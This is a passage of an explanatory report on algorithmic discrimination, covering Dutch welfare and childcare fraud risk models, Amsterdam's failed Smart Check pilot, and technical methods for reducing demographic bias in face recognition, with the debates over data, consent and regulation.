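Western companies were still involved in Xinjiang as suppliers. Kang found that IBM, Dell, Cisco and others sold technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies for years, and that Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019. IBM replied that it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and several of the companies said they had followed export rules. A theory of colonialism that explains this case needs to include both the Chinese state's responsibility and the American companies that profited.

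China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from passing on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. Such software would have to monitor people's speech and writing as well as their faces, and greater accuracy would again make it more dangerous to them.

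## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have sorted people by risk using government records instead of photographs, and some of the same patterns appeared. The tax authority's software gave parents without Dutch nationality higher risk scores when they claimed childcare benefit. Rotterdam's welfare software gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. Amsterdam tried to build a fair alternative but stopped in 2023, after a three-month trial in which the software wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

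### How a risk score is made

An agency builds a risk score from the cases of people it has already investigated. It labels each case by whether investigators found a problem and adds personal details from its files. A training procedure looks for combinations of details that are more common in the problem cases. The resulting program scores other people, and staff investigate those with the highest scores.

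Rotterdam used such a program from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the program, found that it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The program consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each tree corrected mistakes from the ones before it, and the program combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. Some only had to show documents, but inspectors visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

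Records of past investigations can skew the program's scores because they cover only the people inspectors chose to investigate. Suppose inspectors check 100 women after tips from neighbours and find problems in 60 cases. They also check 100 men, chosen because they live in a certain district, and find problems in 20. A program trained on these cases will rate women as three times as risky as men, even if women and men in the city break the rules equally often.

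About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of welfare recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance and later reclaims any excess. From 2011, politicians pushed the tax authority, which runs the scheme, to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew in 2013 because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

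That year the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" for childcare benefit. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation of the model in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones, using dozens of indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. They could not see why an application had scored highly, but they could hold back payment and ask the parents for evidence.

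One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score alone. The regulator found records of the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The tax authority dropped it because it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

The model did not use dual nationality, though public discussion of the scandal often mentions it. It treated someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch. Officials did look up second nationalities when they investigated suspected organised fraud, and the tax authority unlawfully kept this information about Dutch citizens for years.

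The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents can claim the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, so the model could have used lawful residence instead. The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination because it could not show that the tax authority had meant to distinguish people by race or could have foreseen that effect.

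Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further and called the model racial profiling. It argued that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that using it to score fraud risk assumes that people of some origins are more likely to cheat. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is wrong because the model gave parents higher scores for not having Dutch citizenship. The disagreement between Amnesty and the regulator is harder to settle because it depends on how much proof a finding of racial discrimination requires.

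### What happened to the families

Officials could label parents as fraudsters over small mistakes. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or parents paid their own share late or only in part, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

The poorest families could owe the most because the benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. If two families each had a childcare bill of €15,000 and both paid their own share late, the poorer family could have to repay €14,400 and the richer one about €5,000.

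If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the tax authority also assumed, without checking, that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so they could not repay in instalments. Families went into debt, lost their homes or broke up. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents and children, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each, and 42,000 people had come forward by June 2021.

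### Software, law and officials

The model probably selected only a minority of these families. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, officials checked the 100 applications with the highest scores each month, which would come to about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. The tax authority also described a different rule, under which officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, so the true number could be higher. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

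Officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Other officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean islands, which the Netherlands colonised, are Dutch citizens, so the nationality indicator would not have raised their scores. The special team for organised fraud sometimes looked up risk scores for people it was already investigating, but did not use the model to choose its cases.

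The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which contained at least 244,273 people and 30,000 entrepreneurs between 2013 and 2020, according to documents in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen.

The worst consequences came from harsh repayment rules and officials who applied them rigidly. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover its fraud checks, so it had a reason to reclaim benefits even from parents who had not cheated. A model without the nationality indicator would have selected fewer foreign parents, but any family it selected could still have had to repay all its benefits because of a missing signature.

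In September 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) published a study of the tax authority's working methods as a whole, examining how often people of foreign origin faced checks and further action. They were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publication. As a result, the tax authority must now prove that it did not discriminate whenever a parent complains to the institute. The study strengthens the case that the harm went beyond nationality, but it does not show how much of the difference came from the model.

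### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED wanted to examine the code and workings of a fraud model. Lighthouse spent two years on the project and sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city to hand over both the code and the trained model.

The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. Instead, it sent charts that summarised each input, but the web page containing them also held the training data, hidden in its code. The data had no names or addresses. The journalists decided that the public interest justified using it and planned to delete it after publication.

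With the model and the data, they could test any trait in two ways. They could compare the scores of real groups, such as women and men. They could also make two copies of the dataset, list everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and score both. The second test isolates the effect of sex because nothing else about the people changes.

### Which traits raised a score

Lighthouse Reports counted people as flagged if their scores were among the highest 10%:

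| Group | Compared with | Times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| People who had not met the Dutch language requirement | People who had | Almost 2 |
| People with money problems | People without | More than 2 |
| People with poor Dutch on every language measure | People with good Dutch on every measure | 2.22 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

For the last two rows, the journalists changed several traits at once in copies of the data. The migrant mother, for example, is a woman and a parent who has poor Dutch and money problems. As with the darker-skinned women in Gender Shades, the combination had a much larger effect than testing for sex alone would suggest.

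Parents were 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, and changed nothing else, the number flagged was only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the difference therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

Women's average fraud score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only a person's sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Women's other traits lowered their average score, which partly hid this penalty. Comparing the average scores of women and men would therefore have made the model look fairer than it was.

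These tests cannot show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the journalists did not have the results of past investigations. An accurate model would also give young people higher scores if they broke the rules more often, but this model was not very accurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. Since a random check found a problem in 21% of cases, the model would have found one in about 32%, and about two thirds of the people it picked would have done nothing wrong. The other third included people who had broken a rule by accident.

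Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model picked some groups too often, but confirmed that it never used the code. The city changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to WIRED, outside auditors had warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' main findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It said it was working on a new model.

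Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the bias by examining the model's input categories before using it. They trace these categories to older ideas about race, gender and motherhood in Dutch welfare. Their method can identify a suspicious input, but measuring how much that input changes the score requires testing the model.

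### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted its model, Smart Check, to avoid these mistakes. The city aimed to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It gave journalists the code and documents immediately and later ran their tests on its own data, so they could study the results without seeing anyone's file.

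Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that let staff see how each input affected the score. If an application scored above 0.56, the program sent it to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. The program did not reject anyone automatically.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists reviewed the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Leaving out nationality had not prevented bias. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The table converts the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model:

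| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. In the last row, Dutch applicants do worse, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of unnecessary investigations.

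This choice could not make the other rows equal. Suppose the city had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants, without changing how many it flagged correctly. Among non-Dutch applicants, 403 per 1,000 needed no investigation, compared with 530 per 1,000 Dutch applicants, so the 137 mistakes would affect 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch ones. In the last row, the non-Dutch figure would fall to 28%, and the gap with the Dutch figure would almost double.

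A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, with every reduction in one kind of bias increasing another. But as long as a model makes mistakes and the groups differ in how many people need investigating, it cannot make all four rows equal.

The figures also depend on caseworkers' judgements about which applications needed investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct in the table would be mistakes too.

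### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contains 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled as needing investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them with that label. The model can learn that anything associated with a non-Western nationality is a warning sign. One way to break the link is to use these weights:

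| Applicants | Cases | Weight of each case | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Reweighting makes two groups appear equally risky in the training data without changing any labels. In Amsterdam's test, it almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the disadvantage grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged.

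The caseworkers Smart Check was meant to replace were also biased, but differently. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers, so the city decided to try it on real applicants. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

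### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new welfare application in Amsterdam. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, the reverse of the first model's bias.

The model also failed at its main task. The number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to find a problem as when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. One likely reason for the increase is that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The reweighting may have gone too far, or the applicants that summer may have differed from earlier ones. Because the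 model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could not compare its decisions with theirs on the same applications.

In late November 2023 Amsterdam announced that it was ending the Smart Check pilot. The pilot's results had shown that the system was neither fair nor effective, according to MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

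City officials had believed that they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, and the pilot tested that belief. The city's council of welfare clients opposed the project. Even if the pilot had shown equal error rates, Smart Check would have singled people out because they resembled past suspects, and an applicant who had done nothing wrong could still object to that. But stopping the software did not make the caseworkers any fairer.

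### Dutch policy up to 2026

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality. The state secretary for finance apologised in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The data protection authority later fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for the blacklist. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the ministry reported that the data protection authority blamed years of negligence by the tax authority, senior civil servants and the minister.

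The tax authority continued to use automated selection after the fines. In August 2025 the regulator asked it for a plan to test its selection tools, including for discrimination, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows that the tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026.

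Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a fraud scorecard that the Netherlands phased out nationally in 2020. But several municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring method.

In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop large-scale data-driven profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission, which the government set up after the childcare scandal, warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce forbidden distinctions, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports. One of its examples was DUO, the student finance agency, whose checks on grants for students living away from home had disproportionately targeted students with a migration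 background.

With a ban, the same number of investigations would find fewer errors, but Rotterdam's figures suggest that the loss can be modest. Investigators would find a problem with about 210 of 1,000 people chosen at random, compared with about 315 of 1,000 chosen by the model. Random selection would also give everyone the same chance of being checked. It would not make the checks less intrusive or protect a family from a harsh penalty for a small mistake.

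The alternative is to keep profiling under stricter conditions. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) warns that the risk of discrimination remains too great without principled measures, and that political pressure over fraud and faith in technology encourage profiling. The commission had also pushed for a discrimination test, but the test will remain optional, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (19 May 2026).

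## Whether retraining removes the harm

Amsterdam's reweighting is one of five common repairs for software that makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Developers can also balance the training data, change the training objective, set a separate threshold for each group or redesign the network. Each repair can narrow a gap in error rates, but none can make a label such as "kleptomaniac" correct. None works in every case, and some narrow the gap partly by making the software less accurate for the groups it used to work best on.

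### Balanced data

Developers balance a training set to reduce errors caused by having too few examples of a group. They add pictures of that group, or leave out pictures of others, until the numbers are equal.

Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained face matching software on 89 mixtures of African, Asian, white and Indian faces. Every mixture had 5,000 people, with 18 pictures of each. The researchers then tested whether the software could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs for each group. The table shows how often it was right after training on three of the mixtures:

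| Training data | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| 30% African, about 23% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 40% African, 20% from each other group | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

When trained on equal numbers of faces from each group, the software was still nine percentage points more accurate on white faces than on African or Asian ones. Training it on a set that was 40% African faces raised accuracy for three groups and lowered it for white people by less than half a percentage point.

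This result doesn't show that 40% is the right share. Replacing about 80 African people with Indian people in the second mixture raised the variance between groups, the study's measure of bias, from 8.2 to 12.2. Such a small change should not have so large an effect, so some of the differences between mixtures are probably due to chance.

Another result is firmer because the researchers repeated the experiment five times. One kind of software correctly judged 71.8% of pairs of Asian faces after training only on Asian faces, but 76.4% after training only on white faces, so a shortage of Asian faces can't be the whole reason for errors on Asian people. The Asian training pictures may have been less useful, since the faces filled more of the frame than in the test pictures.

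Balancing the training pictures can also narrow a gap by adding mistakes for groups the classifier had handled better. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined several collections into BalancedFace, with pictures spread more evenly across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. A gender classifier trained on it correctly labelled 72.1% of Black women, compared with 65.0% for one trained on FairFace. But it was less accurate than the FairFace classifier for Black men (73.5% compared with 75.8%) and East Asian women (81.0% compared with 84.5%). The researchers split each collection into its own training and test pictures, so some of the change may come from differences between the test pictures. Both classifiers were also far less accurate than the commercial products of 2018, and a more accurate product might respond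 differently to balancing.

Balancing a training set usually requires someone to label every picture, which is expensive. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used a gender classifier's own labels instead. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, the classifier initially identified 97.9% of men correctly but only 48.6% of women. They ran it on FairFace pictures without using the human labels, kept equal numbers of the faces it confidently labeled "male" and "female", and retrained it on them.

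After retraining, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 49 points to five. Accuracy for women rose to 77.3%, but accuracy for men fell from about 98% to 82.4%. Training with human labels gave 96.2% accuracy for both sexes, although the training pictures in that case included some from the same collection as the test pictures.

Balancing reduced accuracy for women from 74.6% to 44.1% when the unlabelled pictures showed only East Asian women. It required half of the pictures to be labelled "male", and all of those labels were wrong.

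### Reweighting and a different objective

A developer who can't collect more pictures of a small group can make each existing picture count for more. During training, the computer calculates a "loss" for each picture, which measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower the average loss across all pictures. Reweighting gives pictures of the smaller group a larger share of that average. A third method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), instead tries to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss.

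Suppose the training data has 900 pictures of one group, with an average loss of 0.1, and 100 of another, with an average loss of 0.5:

| Method | What training tries to lower | Value now | Fall if the smaller group's loss drops by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average over all 1,000 pictures | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reweighting | Average of the two groups' losses | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group DRO | Loss of the worse-off group | 0.50 | 0.10 |

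The same improvement for the smaller group counts five times as much under reweighting as in ordinary training, and ten times as much under Group DRO. Both methods target errors that ordinary training leaves uncorrected because they affect few people. Both require a group label for each training picture, and the network may memorise the few pictures that now count for more. Amsterdam's correction also failed to carry over to new applicants.

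### When fairness measures disagree

Whether a repair has worked can depend on how the tester measures fairness. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, compared several repairs on gender classifiers. They divided people by race and age and also by the lighting and quality of the picture, because a classifier can do well on a group overall and badly on its dim or blurred photographs. These are some of their results for one type of network on the UTKFace collection:

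| Training method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 92.4% | 69.0% | 23.3 |
| Reweighting | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 |
| Group DRO | 89.4% | 72.7% | 16.7 |

Group DRO has the smallest gap between groups, but only because its overall accuracy fell. Reweighting has the highest accuracy for the worst-served group. A regulator who judged fairness by the gap would choose Group DRO, even though it is less accurate than reweighting both overall and for that group.

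The study can't show that reweighting is better than Group DRO. An accuracy of 74.2% would match 23 correct answers out of 31, and with a group that small, chance could move the figure by about 15 points either way. The best method also changed from test to test. With a different type of network, training on pictures with altered lighting and added blur raised the worst group's accuracy on FairFace from 71.4% to 77.4% but lowered it on UTKFace from 74.2% to 71.4%.

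Others have warned against relying on one score. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that research by the company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure is reliable. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reaches a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. He grouped people by the first letter of their names, and in his main example every measure ranks the groups in the same order. The international standard for biometric tests calls for differences and ratios in error rates by group but does not prescribe a single score, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). This is sensible, because a company free to choose its own measure can pick the one that makes its system look best.

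### Group-specific thresholds

Setting a separate match threshold for each group can make false positives less unequal without retraining. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false matches from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches and left searches for everyone else unchanged. Police chiefs might have found this easier to accept than the higher threshold for everyone, which they abandoned in 2024.

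With a higher match threshold for Black women, the police would miss more genuine matches among them. To choose the threshold, an officer or a classifier would have to guess the race and sex of the unknown person in a security camera picture, and gender classifiers have made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. A rule that openly treats people differently by race may also be unlawful, even if it is meant to make errors more equal.

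### A different network design

Networks that learn from the same photographs can differ in how unequal their errors are. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 355 face matching networks, using 29 designs and various settings, on two collections of photographs with equal numbers of men and women. They counted an error when the picture a network ranked as most similar to a person's photograph showed someone else. To measure bias, they counted how many pictures of other people the network ranked above the right one, and compared the average for men with the average for women.

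The most accurate networks were not reliably the fairest. Among those with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and bias was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. The researchers then had a computer search for a design and settings that did well on both. The table compares the new network with the most accurate existing one on the larger collection, before and after three standard repairs:

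| Repair | Existing network: error | Existing network: bias | New network: error | New network: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56% | 0.27 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| Adding wrong labels for the better-served group | 5.87% | 0.32 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
| Training harder to separate faces in the worse-served group | 6.06% | 0.36 | 4.14% | 0.25 |
| Removing information about gender | 4.76% | 0.34 | 6.20% | 0.41 |

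All three repairs made the existing network both less accurate and more biased. The new design reduced bias modestly and left the error rate almost unchanged. On the other collection, adding wrong labels to another new design nearly eliminated the bias, cutting it from 2.18 to 0.03, but raised the error rate from 3.3% to 5.2%.

A new network design targets bias that remains after a developer has balanced the data. Its main drawback is the computing it requires, since the developer has to train many networks to find the design and then replace the old network. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, says that many repairs require demographic labels, need heavy computing or reduce accuracy. Krishnan's alternative uses written captions during training, but it still labels everyone male or female.

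### PULSE and the blurred Obama

In June 2020 someone gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University, and it returned the face of a white man. Researchers then argued publicly about how much of the harm comes from data.

PULSE can turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024. *PULSE* (2020) explains that the program searches the faces a separate image generator can produce until it finds one that matches the small picture when shrunk. Many different faces would look the same at that size, so the program invents a face rather than restoring the original.

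Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the image generator under discussion had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and was then co-leading Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) reproduces the exchange. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) reports that hundreds of people joined in, and argues that blaming the data let many researchers treat social inequality as outside their field.

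LeCun was largely right about the cause of this picture. The Duke researchers cite a finding that 72.6% of the generator's faces looked white and 10.1% looked Black. They also tested other explanations, but starting the search from more places and widening it made no difference. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people's pictures and 83.4% of white people's, too small a gap to explain what users had seen. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reports a test of PULSE with a generator trained on animal pictures, half of them cats. With that generator, PULSE appeared to pass three tests of fairness, failing only when the blurred picture was a single pixel.

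The result also depends on how the program chooses a face. If 70% of the faces that fit a blurred picture are white and 30% are Black, a program that always returns the more likely kind will return a white face every time. With the same data, a program that picks at random from the faces that fit will return a Black face 30% of the time. The 2021 paper recommends a method that picks at random.

Differences between network designs later confirmed Gebru's point that data is not the only source of harm. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) argues that bias can also enter through the choice of problem, the design of the algorithm, and how the model is built and used. One of Stinson's examples involves no training. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most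 of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer than others to start. Correcting the data would not have prevented this, because the pupils' names were already accurate.

A generator retrained on balanced data would render fewer Black men as white, but it would still invent faces. Police searching a database for one of those faces would be looking for someone who does not exist.

LeCun and Gebru disagreed less than their posts suggest. Tao and Varshney point out that Gebru had herself written about datasets that reproduce or amplify society's biases. She was objecting to a habit of treating every harm as a fault in the data, whereas LeCun was explaining why one picture came out wrong.

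### The price of better data

More varied training data has to come from real people, and companies have sometimes collected it on terms that were bad for those people. In January 2019, for example, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million Flickr photographs, to help researchers make face software fairer. IBM had added measurements of each face, including distances between features, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

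NBC News reported in March 2019 that photographers and the people in their pictures had not known about IBM's collection. IBM offered to remove pictures if their owners sent links to them, but it had not published a list of the pictures it had taken. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting people's face data, and in 2020 residents of the state sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the collection. In 2022 a federal judge ruled in favour of Amazon and Microsoft because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois, but did not decide whether the people in the pictures had been treated fairly.

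Google wanted darker-skinned faces for a similar reason. It was developing face unlock for a phone, and the feature had to work on every skin tone. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors had offered people $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned. Several workers said their managers had sent them to find homeless people in Atlanta, and had told them to call the scan a "selfie game" and rush people through the consent form. Google confirmed that it was collecting faces to make the feature fairer, suspended the work and began an investigation.

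If the workers' accounts are accurate, the project would have reduced errors for darker-skinned customers by misleading darker-skinned people who were too poor to turn down $5. The phone might have worked better for everyone, but that would not have made up for how the project treated the people in Atlanta.

Sony has shown that a company can collect photographs of faces on better terms. In November 2025, Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI described the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in Nature. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their photographs. They also described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. Sony found that some programs were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", partly because their hairstyles varied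 more. IBM's researchers had found something similar about short hair in 2018.

FHIBE is mainly for testing, and its terms restrict its use in training. It would also be too small to train a modern face network, since IBM's collection had about 100 times as many pictures. It averages only about 24 people per country or territory, so error rates for many individual places would be unreliable. FHIBE therefore shows that companies can measure bias with people's consent, but not that they can get consent for enough data to remove that bias.

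### Repair, regulation or abolition

Some industry bodies believe efforts to fix the bias are working. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which had defended Amazon against the second audit, argued in a 2020 report that the critics were wrong because the most accurate matching algorithms NIST tested had little or no detectable bias. On this view, governments should buy good products and set standards for them instead of banning the technology. The companies' rapid improvements after *Gender Shades* support this position, as does the replacement algorithm that British police have bought.

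However, the algorithm that performs best in a laboratory may not be the one in use. British police kept software with a known bias for years, and NIST's tests still showed gaps between groups in September 2026, as Singal reported. ITIF can answer that buyers should replace bad software sooner. Its argument is weaker for software such as the Uyghur alarm, which does more harm as it improves.

A second group wants rules and audits alongside repair. Raji, Gebru, Mitchell and colleagues support audits but describe their limits in *Saving Face* (2020). A company may improve only the task, groups and benchmark that the auditors tested. Auditors who look for faces from under-represented groups may invade the privacy of the people they want to protect. If voluntary audits have these weaknesses, lawmakers can require regular tests on the tasks customers use the products for, publish the results and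 give a regulator the power to stop a product.

Such a system works only if somebody acts on the results, and the British police chiefs did so for only about a month. A regulator with legal powers might have held them to the stricter threshold. But a certificate of fairness can also help keep an objectionable product in use, because officials can point to equal error rates when people ask why they are under surveillance at all.

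Others think some systems should not exist. In a 2019 essay, Luke Stark, a scholar of technology and society, called facial recognition "the plutonium of AI". Stark argues that reducing faces to numbers makes it easy to sort people by race and gender, and that this danger is inherent in the software. In Stark's view, facial recognition, like plutonium, has few legitimate uses and needs strict control. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to help the software recognise them better, because police and other powerful institutions will control it.

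This position addresses harms that retraining cannot fix, but a ban would also prevent correct matches that identify an attacker or a missing child. Refusing to improve software that police will use anyway leaves Black people exposed to more false matches in the meantime. Police without the software would still rely on witnesses, who also misidentify people.
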